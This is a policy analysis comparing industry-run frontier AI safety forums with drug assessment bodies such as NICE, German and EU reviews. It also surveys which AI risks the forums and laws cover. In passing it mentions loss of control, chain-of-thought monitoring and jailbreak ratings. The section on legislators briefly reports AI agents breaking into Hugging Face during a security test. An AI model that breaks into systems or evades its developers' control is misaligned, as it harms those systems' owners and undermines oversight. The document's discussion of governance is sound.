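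Nguyen and colleagues object most strongly to industry acting as the convenor. They think industry can pay for and staff most of what is missing but cannot supply its own neutral convenor, and they say that lab leaders admit this in private. They would split the work into three separate parts. Bodies without industry money would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The labs would pay for common testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons. Institutions with a public-interest record, such as the research organisation RAND, would run the evaluations. Companies currently let evaluators in at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, so Nguyen and colleagues would also tie any industry money to guaranteed access over several years. This seems better than adding a few independent board members, because a board can only judge models that the companies let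 it see.

Firms outside the three labs complain more directly. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He did not dispute that AI needs guardrails, but he questioned who writes them, who may take part and whose interests they protect. Axios makes a similar point about cost, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a certification process requires, while start-ups and open-source developers mostly do not.

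Hassabis's exemption for weaker models deals with part of this, since a small firm with an ordinary model would have no obligations to the body. But it does not help a firm that catches up. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-model developers may also find some rules much harder to follow than the labs do. A lab that discovers a dangerous flaw after release can change the model on its own servers, but a developer that has published a model cannot alter downloaded copies. A seemingly neutral requirement to fix flaws after release could therefore determine in practice whether anyone may publish a frontier model. Open-source representatives on the board could raise this problem while the rule was still a draft.

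The other critics want different things. Huang told a conference in September that predictions of AI destroying humanity have no basis in science, an objection that would apply equally to a government regulator. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability and regulation instead of voluntary pledges. According to 李, one person who had worked with the FMF doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies in response to public worry. The labs can answer that doubt only once SAFA, or a similar body, tells one of its own founders to hold back a model.

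## Who can put a drug on the assessment list or keep it off

No frontier AI body has yet had to choose which of its founders' models to examine. Drug assessment bodies routinely make similar choices. In England, companies have no vote on which medicines NICE, the national assessment body, appraises, but they can stop an appraisal by not submitting evidence. Since 2019, about one in five NICE appraisals has ended without a recommendation, nearly always because the company submitted no evidence.

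### A drug's path through NICE

The search for drugs to appraise starts well before they go on sale. Staff at the Innovation Observatory, a national research centre at Newcastle University, do this "horizon scanning" by reading trial registries, press releases and news reports, and by meeting companies to discuss their products in development. They then check their findings against UK PharmaScan, a database in which companies record their forthcoming products. Under NICE's older guide, *Selecting technologies*, a company should put forward its own unlicensed drug through UK PharmaScan, but doctors, researchers and patients may also suggest treatments to the Observatory.

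A company cannot keep a drug off the list by staying quiet at this stage. Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues (2023), who work at the Observatory, describe a few cases in *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* in which it could not get a company to discuss its licensing plans. Staff sent the drug to NICE anyway and estimated the timing from public details such as the trial's phase and completion date. Poor information makes the timing less reliable. NICE returned 27 topics for further monitoring, usually because the Observatory had submitted them too early.

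NICE selects new medicines for appraisal largely by a rule set in a voluntary scheme for branded medicines. The Department of Health and Social Care (2026) describes the scheme as a non-contractual agreement between the government and the industry's trade association, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI). Under the 2019 version, NICE committed to appraising every medicine with a new active ingredient and every significant new use of an existing one, unless it had a clear reason not to. The 2024 version, known as VPAG, kept this commitment.

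In March 2026, NICE (2026) set out the details in a draft manual for public consultation. Medicines that meet the scheme's criteria go straight to appraisal. NICE may exclude a medicine if, for example, it differs from an existing product only by a minor change of dose, but it then asks NHS England to support the decision. For medical devices and guidelines, a board drawn from NICE's own directorates votes after weighing six criteria, including the effects on budgets and health inequalities. The health department and NHS England see the briefings beforehand but have no seats on the board. Only about 6 percent of the health technologies that outsiders suggest to NICE go on to become guidance.

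Companies have no vote on individual medicines, but their trade association negotiated the rule that selects most of them for appraisal. Barham, who advised the health department on the 2019 scheme, infers in *Time to ask companies why they don't submit to NICE?* that the industry sees value in appraisals, since NHS funding follows a positive recommendation.

Once ministers have formally referred a drug to NICE, the company decides whether to submit evidence on how well it works and what it costs. In December 2025, for example, NICE selected a significant new use of an existing medicine, but suspended the appraisal on 19 February 2026 because the company would not submit any evidence. It suspended another appraisal for the same reason on 23 June.

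| Step | Who acts | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | Innovation Observatory | Early information about trials and licensing plans |
| Notification | The company or the Observatory | It can put its own drug forward, but cannot stop the Observatory from doing so |
| Selection | NICE, mostly by automatic rule | No vote, though its trade association negotiated the rule |
| Referral | Health ministers | No formal role |
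| Evidence submission | The company | Whether to submit, and what |
| Appraisal | An independent committee | The price it offers, and whether to withdraw |

Khan and colleagues followed 693 topics that the Observatory sent to NICE between April 2017 and October 2021. NICE prioritised 94 percent of them. By November 2021, 70 topics had led to published guidance, while NICE had suspended or terminated work on 137, most often because the company had withdrawn its licence application or decided to send NICE no evidence. Many topics were still in progress, so these proportions will have changed, but most topics that dropped out did so after NICE had selected them, mainly because of decisions by companies.

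### Nominating and selecting in other countries

Teerawattananon, Rattanavipapong and colleagues (2019), in *Landscape analysis of health technology assessment (HTA)*, surveyed representatives of nine Asian systems: Bhutan, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand. Some let companies nominate drugs for assessment, but none lets them take part in the selection. In Singapore, public healthcare institutions nominate most topics, and the authorities periodically invite companies to suggest others. In India, companies have to nominate through a government body.

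In Taiwan, nominating a drug nearly always leads to an assessment, because a manufacturer may apply at any time to have it listed for national insurance and the assessment unit accepts every application the insurer refers to it. Taiwan and Malaysia each reported about 50 assessments a year, the most in the survey, while Bhutan reported two or three. Teerawattananon and colleagues suggest that Taiwan and Malaysia assess more because they accept evidence from companies instead of doing all the work themselves. A small agency can assess many more drugs this way, but it then depends on companies being willing to submit evidence.

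*Topic identification, selection, and prioritization for health technology assessment in selected countries* (Bidonde, Lauvrak and colleagues, 2024) combines a literature review, a survey and ten interviews to study countries where formal assessment is fairly new. Of 20 survey responses about where topics come from, 16 named government departments or officials, 13 named manufacturers and nine named patients or the public. Only five named a formal early-warning or horizon-scanning process. Companies' proposals probably carry more weight where nobody else is looking systematically for new drugs. Three further countries reported that they had no selection process and that manufacturers proposed the topics, alone or with the decision maker.

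Interviewees also described pressure on the process itself. One said drug companies had called the system in their country too transparent and threatened not to supply drugs there, because other countries would see the prices. A company with that much leverage can affect the rules for every drug, even without a vote.

Experts elsewhere have similar worries. *Health technology assessment in Eastern Europe and Central Asia* (Sucu, Migliore and colleagues, 2026) reports that 82 percent of its 22 respondents, or about 18 people, rated the influence of the drug and device industries as a relevant or very relevant threat to assessment in their countries. An equal share gave insufficient funding the same rating. The respondents were recruited through existing professional networks, and 12 of them came from Kazakhstan and Türkiye. The survey is evidence that insiders are concerned about industry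 influence, but it can't measure how often companies get their way.

The plans for SAFA don't yet separate nominating topics from selecting them. Unless the staff who write its benchmarks are independent of its founders, developers would do both. None of the nine Asian systems allows drug companies to do both.

### Appraisals that end without evidence

Zubir Ahmed, a British health minister, gave Parliament the official share of NICE appraisals terminated in each financial year (Ahmed 2026, *Drugs and Medical Treatments*).

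| Financial year | Share of appraisals terminated |
|---|---|
| 2019/20 | 17.5% |
| 2020/21 | 20.0% |
| 2021/22 | 19.4% |
| 2022/23 | 22.8% |
| 2023/24 | 18.5% |
| 2024/25 | 18.2% |

In another written answer three weeks later, Ahmed counted 82 terminations between 2019 and 2024, or 19 percent of appraisals, against 26, or 7 percent, in the previous five years. Liu, Groves and Hendry, who work for the consultancy MAP Patient Access, found in *Increasing Termination Rates of NICE Technology and Highly Specialised Technology Appraisals* (2024) that the share of appraisals terminated rose from 3 percent in 2018 to 19 percent in 2019. They attribute the increase mainly to the new voluntary scheme, which brought drugs to NICE whether or not their makers planned to sell them in Britain. They also think NICE began to close stalled appraisals more actively.

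NICE's *Medicines data* (2025), a report to its board, also attributes the jump to the rule change. If this is right, the jump does not show that companies became less cooperative. Before 2019, a company could sometimes avoid an appraisal without anyone recording it, because NICE had never put the drug on its list. Under automatic selection, some such cases became terminations, which outsiders can count.

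Terminations now keep more drugs out of routine NHS use than refusals do. NICE reports that it approved 91 percent of the medicines it appraised in 2024/25, but this excludes terminations. When they are included, about 18 percent of appraisals that year ended in termination, 75 percent in some form of approval and 7 percent in refusal. ABPI (2026) finds a similar ratio of terminations to refusals, using the trade association's own count of medicines licensed in Europe. Of 220 uses that reached an outcome at NICE, 45 were terminated because the company withdrew or did not respond, and NICE refused 16.

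The NHS does not have to fund a drug routinely after a termination, so doctors usually have to apply for it one patient at a time. Terminations also limit research. In *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*, Wheaton and Bujkiewicz (2025) had to leave out 16 of 65 cancer appraisals that NICE published between February 2022 and May 2023, because the company had made no submission and there were no documents to read.

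The count rose again in 2025. pharmaphorum's *Highlights from the UK's December 2025 VPAG metrics* reports 14 terminations in part of the 2025/26 financial year, compared with 16 in all of 2024/25. But these were only 14 percent of NICE's recommendations over the period, so NICE may just have been doing more work. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *12 December 2025 minutes* (2026), a NICE official told a meeting with industry that such peaks were normal and did not need immediate action.

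### Why companies stay away

Companies can give NICE a reason for withdrawing, and consultancies have sorted these reasons by type. *A Turning Tide on NICE's HTA Termination Rate?* (Gaultney, Ferguson and Woodward, 2026) uses a database of 123 terminations from 2008 to June 2025, built by their employer, IQVIA, which advises drug companies. In 37 percent, the company gave no explanation or said it was not launching the drug in Britain for that use. Another 28.5 percent involved too little evidence, and about a quarter involved cost-effectiveness or commercial concerns.

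In *What Is Driving the Increase in Terminated NICE Appraisals?*, written for another consultancy, Petauri, Grant classified the terminations from nearly the same period and attributed 33 percent to doubts about cost-effectiveness and only 15 percent to insufficient clinical evidence. The two analyses' figures for insufficient evidence differ almost twofold, so the totals evidently depend a good deal on how analysts interpret short company statements.

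Grant also found that no company cited cost-effectiveness between 2008/09 and 2010/11, but 46 percent did between 2023/24 and 2025/26. Clinical evidence and problems with NHS implementation generally became less common reasons over time. Companies terminated few appraisals in the early years, so the zero is probably based on a handful of cases, which makes the later figure more informative.

In November 2024, NICE and the ABPI asked companies why they had withdrawn drugs from assessment. Companies said they had expected NICE to find the drug not clinically effective or not cost-effective in 32 of the 46 uses they discussed, and gave commercial reasons for the other 14. Almost 80 percent of the terminations concerned new uses of existing medicines. Barham, in *Changes to UK's VPAG*, reports from a freedom of information reply that the interviewers spoke to nine drug companies, which accounted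 for about half of the 93 terminations between January 2019 and June 2024. NICE withheld the companies' names. The sample left out companies that had seldom withdrawn, and the ABPI represents the industry, so the results are best read as the position of the companies that withdraw most.

Price can deter a company from submitting evidence even when the new use would be profitable by itself. As Barham explained in the earlier article, the NHS typically pays one price per brand, so a discount for a new use applies to all the old ones. Suppose a drug costs £20,000 a year and 5,000 patients take it, bringing in £100 million. A new use would add 1,000 patients, but NICE would approve it only at £15,000. At that price, all 6,000 patients would bring in £90 million. The company would lose £10 million a year if NICE approved the new use, so it sends no evidence. This would explain why terminations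 are concentrated in medicines with several uses.

Too little evidence is a plausible reason in some cases, especially for drug combinations and rare diseases. But drugs often succeed despite weak evidence. Of the appraisals that Wheaton and Bujkiewicz could read, 18 relied on surrogate endpoints, which are intermediate measures used in place of survival, such as the time before a cancer grows. Companies supported 12 of the 37 surrogates with clinical opinion alone and seven with no evidence. NICE still recommended 15 of the 18 drugs for routine use, and two more through a cancer fund.

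Many of the uses that companies withdrew were available in other countries. NICE gives a figure of 101, or 55 percent, for availability in Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Barham noticed that this did not fit with a total of 93 terminations. The numbers do fit if NICE counted each of the 46 uses once for each of the four countries, which makes 184 combinations, of which 101 is 55 percent. If so, a lack of evidence is unlikely to be the main obstacle in the 101 cases where the drug was available, although other countries apply different tests.

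A company may also withdraw to avoid a public refusal. Gaultney and colleagues suggest that some leave early to save the cost of an appraisal, which includes a fee to NICE, and to protect their reputation. NICE's approval may help to persuade payers abroad, so a refusal could presumably make them harder to persuade. In the IQVIA database, 15 appraisals ended after the company sent evidence, six of them after NICE published draft guidance. These six look most like strategic withdrawals, although the company may simply have learned from the draft that its price was too high.

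The rule change explains most of the jump in 2019, and price seems to best explain which drugs have dropped out since. But expecting a refusal is hard to separate from wanting to avoid one, which is the problem of anticipated reactions that Bachrach and Baratz took from Friedrich. NICE's limit on what it will pay keeps out drugs that its committees never discuss, so the company's silence reflects NICE's power as well as its own.

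Companies that cite price also stand to gain if the limit goes up. In April 2026, after a trade deal with the United States, NICE raised both ends of its usual range by £5,000, to £25,000–£35,000 per quality-adjusted life year (one year in full health). Gaultney and colleagues expect fewer terminations as a result. Barham is less sure, because companies may have other reasons for staying away. Barham also cites an estimate by the health economists Karl Claxton and Mark Sculpher that spending another £1 billion on drugs would cause over 4,500 deaths a year by taking money from other care.

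The new limit is a partial test of the price explanation. If that explanation is right, terminations should fall, particularly for drugs just above the old limit. But American policy could obscure the result, because the United States is trying to tie its drug prices to lower ones abroad, which would give companies another reason to avoid a low British price. Officials at the December 2025 meeting could not yet see a clear effect in their data.

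### Patient organisations with company funding

Patient organisations give evidence in NICE appraisals, and some receive money from the companies involved. Mandeville and colleagues (2019, BMJ) examined 53 organisations that contributed to 41 appraisals published in 2015 and 2016. Thirty-eight of the organisations had accepted funding from the maker of the drug or of a competing product in the year of the appraisal or the year before. Organisations had such funding on 92 of the 117 occasions when they contributed.

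NICE's committees knew about only 30 of the 144 ties that Mandeville and colleagues identified. NICE's policy did not require patient groups to disclose 71 of the other 114. A committee could therefore hear from a company and from a patient group it funded without knowing they were connected. The study measured funding and disclosure, so it does not show that the money changed what the groups said or what NICE decided. Patients with a serious illness have their own reasons to want a new drug, and a group funded by a rival company might be less keen on it.

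Patient groups also draw attention to missing appraisals. The Blood Cancer Alliance, a coalition of charities, has raised concerns about companies that do not submit. According to Ahmed (2025), in *Blood Cancer*, companies had withdrawn from 31 percent of NICE's blood cancer appraisals since August 2019, compared with 21 percent for all cancers. Charities can press NICE to pay more or companies to charge less, but company funding may make it harder to press companies.

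### Rules for missing evidence in Germany and the EU

Since 2011, launching a medicine with a new active ingredient in Germany has automatically triggered a review, so nobody has to choose the drug. The company must send a dossier to the Federal Joint Committee, in which doctors, hospitals and health insurers decide what public insurance covers. Failing to send one does not stop the review and costs the company money. Within six months, the committee decides whether the drug offers an added benefit over standard treatment.

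If the dossier is missing, or still incomplete after the committee has asked for the rest, German law treats the drug's added benefit as unproven. Insurers then negotiate the price on that basis. A drug without a proven added benefit should normally cost no more than the standard treatment, and the law calls for an even lower price if the company failed to provide a proper dossier. For rare-disease drugs, a licence counts as proof of some added benefit until annual sales pass a set limit. A company that dislikes the price can leave the German market, and some have.

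The European Union selects medicines automatically but responds more weakly when a company submits no evidence. Since January 2025, new cancer medicines and advanced therapies, such as gene and cell treatments, have gone through a joint clinical assessment when their makers apply for an EU licence. Rare-disease medicines will follow in 2028 and other new medicines in 2030. National experts write one report on the clinical evidence, and each country then decides for itself on value and price.

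If the company misses the deadline, or doesn't supply missing parts of the dossier when asked, the group of national assessment bodies discontinues the joint assessment and the European Commission publishes the reasons. A company can therefore stop the European report by not responding, but member states may then ask it for the evidence themselves and continue their national reviews. The German rule still applies if the company launches the drug in Germany.

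### Missing evidence about AI models

AI developers can avoid assessment more easily than drug companies can. A drug company that declines a NICE appraisal gives up routine sales to the NHS, yet companies still decline about one in five. In most places, an AI developer can decline an evaluation and sell its model anyway. Companies in the NICE interviews mostly withheld drugs they expected to fail, which helps explain why NICE approves 91 percent of the rest. If AI developers choose which models to submit for voluntary testing, a high pass rate will likewise be little evidence about the models they withhold.

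Outsiders also know less about AI models than about drugs. The Innovation Observatory can follow a drug through public trial registries even if its maker won't share information, and a licensing regulator has usually seen the trial data. But an AI developer can train a model without announcing it, and often holds the only test results. An AI body that relied on companies to volunteer information might not know which evaluations were missing.

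Automatic selection would deal with part of this. A standards body could require every member to report each model trained above a certain amount of computing power, and could publish the name of any developer that refused an evaluation. Naming them would make refusals visible, as the 2019 rule did at NICE, but would not produce the missing evidence.

The German presumption goes further. It would treat a model as if it had crossed the capability threshold when its developer sent no results on, say, biological weapons. Developers would then have a reason to submit results, since a reassuring test result would leave them better off than sending nothing. Assessors would also need to check that the evidence was complete, or a developer could escape the presumption by submitting only a few easy tests.

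Germany can enforce its presumption because public insurers pay for most prescriptions. Neither the plan for SAFA nor the White House accord gives anyone comparable leverage over developers. Large customers could provide some by refusing to buy models without a complete evaluation. A small country would have more difficulty, since a developer could leave its market, as drug companies sometimes do, and users there would lose access.

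## Which AI risks the forums take up

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) works on the misuse of AI for biological, nuclear and cyber attacks, on the security of AI models, and on companies' own safety policies. It appears to have no published rule for choosing which risks to work on, and it has added only one subject since 2024. Governments' lists of AI risks overlap heavily with the FMF's. The clearest difference is harmful manipulation, the use of AI to distort what people believe or do on a large scale. The European Union lists it as a major risk, but the FMF has never published anything devoted to it.

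### From workshop to publication

The Frontier Model Forum usually handles a risk by opening a workstream, a standing programme on one subject, then convening experts and publishing a brief. In August 2024 it announced workstreams on biology, cyberattacks and the security of AI systems, as well as two on methods, one for safety evaluations and one for companies' safety frameworks. The biology workstream consulted outside specialists from early on, but the cyber and security workstreams began with the firms' own staff, so outsiders had less early chance to influence those subjects.

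Nuclear security, the one later addition, is the best documented. In 2025 the FMF and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a non-governmental research organisation, held a series of workshops with AI and nuclear experts. The FMF's annual report for that year listed no nuclear workstream, but one had appeared by January 2026, when the FMF published the workshops' findings in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*.

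The nuclear workshops dealt only with whether AI could help malicious people cause a disaster, which left out faults in the AI systems that nuclear plants use. The experts warned that it would be hard to make progress without access to highly classified information, so the group concentrated on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of facilities instead of weapons development. This was sensible, but it means that secrecy, as well as the size of the danger, determined the scope. The experts also doubted that AI developers were best placed to help. A would-be bomb-maker's main obstacle is getting the material, so better protection for facilities might achieve more than tests of AI models.

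Legislators, by contrast, often take up a subject because something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a security test. In *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reports that by late August Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to a major AI bill. An incident can force a subject onto a legislature's agenda even if the companies concerned would prefer to avoid it. The FMF can also respond to incidents, but its members decide whether it does.

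### What the FMF has published

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and one research update up to 31 July 2026. Sorted by title, they fall into these groups:

| Subject | Workstream announced | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | August 2024 | 5 |
| Cyberattacks | August 2024 | 2 |
| Security of AI systems | August 2024 | 3 |
| Safety frameworks and evaluations | August 2024, as two workstreams | 9 |
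| Nuclear security | By January 2026 | 1 |
| Other | None | 4 |

The "other" group contains briefs on measuring training compute, sharing information about incidents, testing models in several languages for weapons and cyber risks, and chain-of-thought monitorability (whether people can follow a model's written reasoning well enough to catch bad behaviour). Nine of the 24 publications concern a particular kind of attack, and all nine are about weapons or cyberattacks. No title mentions manipulation, persuasion, mental health or employment.

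Counting titles is a crude method, because a general report on frameworks may discuss many risks. The nuclear update, for example, warns that attackers might use AI to deceive a plant's staff, so the FMF considers manipulation as a means to a nuclear attack. The FMF also holds some work back. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, experts must review nuclear-related information before release, because publishing it could help attackers. The count may therefore understate the FMF's work on weapons, though probably not its work on manipulation, where secrecy matters less.

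A February 2026 security brief covers adversarial distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The copied model may lack the original's safeguards, which is a safety problem. But copying also costs the member firms money, so the subject would interest them even if the danger to the public were small.

Later in 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) expanded its cyber work with a system for rating how dangerous different jailbreaks are. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites public comments until 21 December 2026. Outsiders can suggest changes to the ratings, but the members have already chosen the subject and agreed on a first version. Outsiders would have more influence over the agenda if they could comment before the members chose the subject.

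### The FMF's list beside the others

A frontier AI framework is a company's policy for managing the most severe risks from its models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from June 2025, names four features that make a risk suitable for such a policy:

- The model makes the harm noticeably more likely than existing tools, such as search engines, already do.
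- The harm could be very large, such as severe injury to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage.
- There is a credible way for the harm to happen, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could be sudden or irreversible.

The report finds an emerging consensus on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour. Autonomous behaviour includes AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend and systems that rapidly improve themselves. Each member's framework covered at least two of the three. By February 2026, every member's framework identified cyberattacks as a key risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

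The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a useful comparison for the forums' choice of risks. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It specifies four systemic risks: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or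 theft.

Companies often revise their frameworks, so the entries below describe the versions that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had in place at the end of 2025.

| Risk | FMF | Company frameworks | EU Code | American laws and bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Biology and nuclear workstreams | All six; Meta covers only chemical and biological | Yes | SB 53 |
| Cyberattacks | Workstream | All six, though Anthropic had set no formal threshold | Yes | SB 53, if the model acts without human oversight |
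| Loss of control | Consensus domain, no workstream | Several, including Google and, as a research subject, OpenAI | Yes | SB 53 |
| Self-improving AI | Part of the autonomy domain, no workstream | All except Meta | A capability to consider, not one of the four risks | FRONTIER Act draft, November 2026; not named in SB 53 |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Google only | Yes | Not in SB 53 |
| Theft, extortion and other crimes by an unsupervised model | No | No separate category | Not one of the four risks | SB 53 |
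| Addiction and loss of skills | No | No | Not one of the four risks | Not in SB 53 |

Risk categories with similar names can differ in scope. The FMF's cyber work is largely about AI that helps human attackers. SB 53's cyber provision applies when the model itself attacks without meaningful oversight, so a criminal who used a model as an assistant might fall outside it. SB 53 also has a lower damage threshold, starting at $1 billion, while the FMF report refers to tens of billions. SB 53 has influenced later drafts. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal draft from June 2026 largely follows the state laws' definitions of catastrophic risk. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also uses the concept.

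Companies wrote about self-improving AI before legislators did. OpenAI's framework has tracked it since April 2025, and Anthropic's framework covered automated AI research even earlier. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier models, added a category for it only in the revised draft of November 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a rival draft, the SAFE AI Act, as the first bill to tackle the problem directly. That bill would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require meaningful human oversight. This sequence is evidence against the theory that developers keep every inconvenient risk off the agenda, because a rule on self-improvement would restrict their own research.

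However, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) itself has done little on model autonomy. Its *FMF Information Sharing* page lists autonomy, weapons and cyberattacks among the "capabilities of concern" that members may warn each other about, but only weapons and cyberattacks have workstreams. Autonomy has received the least joint work of the three consensus domains, although it is the risk that comes most directly from the developers' own plans.

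The table shows which risks appear on which lists, but not who influenced whom. Companies took part in the consultations behind several of the public lists, so where a company and a government agree, one may have copied the other or both may have relied on the same experts. A gap in the table does not prove neglect, because most developers cover matters such as hate speech and self-harm in separate policies rather than in their frontier frameworks.

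### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of its most serious risks. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if each risk was at "medium" or lower after safeguards. It rated several models "medium" for persuasion, so a model rated one level higher would have needed stronger safeguards before release.

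OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 removed persuasion and tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It said that a tracked risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its published rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of people who misuse its products.

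There is a reasonable case for this change. Propaganda usually works gradually, and a company can often detect a campaign and close the accounts behind it, but it can't withdraw a biological weapon in the same way. The new arrangement also acts later, because an investigation of misuse starts after people have begun to use a model, whereas a capability test can stop its release.

Difficulty of measurement is a weaker reason for dropping persuasion. In its January 2025 system card for o3-mini, OpenAI compared AI-written arguments with people's replies on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The models' arguments were more persuasive than a human reply roughly 80 to 90 percent of the time. The test covers single written arguments and not mass manipulation, which is much harder to study. Many tests for biological risk have a similar limitation, because they measure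 whether a model can answer difficult laboratory questions and not whether anyone could build a weapon with its help.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's decision, Google did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The addition covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The risk therefore no longer appears only on public lists. OpenAI and Google had similar evidence and presumably similar commercial interests, so industry influence alone can't explain their different decisions.

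The disagreement may explain the FMF's silence. The FMF describes many of its findings as the consensus of its member firms. If it takes up only the subjects that nearly all its members accept, a single large company can keep a risk off the list by leaving it out of its own framework, without openly opposing its inclusion. Bachrach and Baratz might have called this a nondecision, even if nobody intended it.

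### Evidence about industry's influence

People who study AI policy commonly believe that companies influence its agenda. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture. Fifteen mentioned agenda setting as a channel for industry influence, more than any other channel. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten academic capture and nine information management. The experts worried that industry might prevent or weaken regulation, and that rules might favour some policy goals too heavily over others. That last concern could apply to a list of risks that is strict about weapons but omits everything else.

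The interviews record informed people's views in 2024, before the EU Code, SB 53 and most of the FMF's publications existed. They can't show how often companies succeeded. An expert might also name agenda setting because it can be used to explain many outcomes, including some that would have happened anyway.

Public hearings show more directly how companies present AI to lawmakers. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. It identifies three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies protect American values.

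Leach's clearest example of influence concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI tools might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned the same two goals among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification. On this point, the order of events fits Leach's account.

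Leach's argument is less convincing on the inevitability of AI. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive who told the third hearing that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same image. But Booker used it at the first hearing, so he can't have taken it from the executive's testimony. Leach also interprets Blumenthal's doubt that a pause would happen as unwillingness to slow the technology or limit the companies' power. Yet in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a framework that would have required licences for advanced models.

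The witness list is also less lopsided than Leach suggests. She writes that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, at ten out of 16, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses and labels eight of them simply as tech industry. Her count is higher if it includes academics with industry ties, such as Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus. Three of the eight ran small companies that work on synthetic voices or on detecting fake media, and only three came from firms in the FMF. One hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, and the FMF has no workstream on either. The senators evidently did not take their subjects from the FMF, even if industry witnesses influenced how they discussed them.

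Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that the AI field overlooks addiction to AI systems and deskilling, the loss of abilities that people no longer practise. They searched for keywords in the technical documents of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, from 2022 to 2025. Developers regularly discussed discrimination, harmful content, malicious use and factual errors, but seldom effects on users' minds. Papers at leading AI conferences followed the same pattern, and in 2025 only ten of about 18,000 concerned cognitive or mental health. Two of the papers Chalkidis and Søgaard found dealt with addiction, and none with deskilling.

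Ten papers make up half a percent of even the roughly 2,000 papers on AI safety that year. A keyword search of titles and abstracts will miss some relevant work, such as studies of flattering chatbots that never use the word "addiction", but the share would still be small unless the search missed a great deal. The search covers documents and publications, so it can't show whether a company has quietly adjusted a product to discourage overuse.

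Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the neglect. Companies concentrate on risks that the law already covers. They also prefer work that attracts customers, whereas a rule telling users to take a break would make products less attractive. Some harms, such as violent images, are easier to identify than others, such as a gradual loss of skill. Researchers favour problems on which they can make quick progress. Universities tend to follow the companies, which have the money, the computing power and much of the talent. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that this list rests heavily on their own perception. Only two of the five reasons concern the companies' commercial power, and the others would also affect a public body.

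### The case for severity and measurability

The simplest defence of the FMF's list is that its members chose the worst risks that anyone could test for. Part of this defence holds up well, because bodies with different interests have identified the same core risks. The EU's list and SB 53 both include weapons and cyberattacks. The International AI Safety Report, a review by independent experts that Bengio chairs, has covered both, along with loss of control. The FMF, a trade group, is unlikely to have invented the fear that AI might help someone make a pathogen.

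But the public lists are generally longer. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which the UK government published in 2023 before its AI safety summit, named societal harms as well as misuse and loss of control. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, discussed the manipulation of public opinion and effects on employment. The February 2026 edition has a section on human autonomy that considers people's reliance on AI. Independent scientists seem to think there are serious risks beyond those on the FMF's list, although they were surveying the evidence, not writing a list for companies to act on.

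Ease of measurement only partly explains which risks the forums take up. The Frontier Model Forum includes autonomous behaviour among the consensus domains, though it admits that established methods of assessment are lacking. It left out persuasion, for which OpenAI had a working test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposal for federal rules, likewise notes that metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control do not yet exist. Difficulty of measurement may still explain why autonomy has no workstream, since experts can't easily agree on best practice for tests that nobody has designed.

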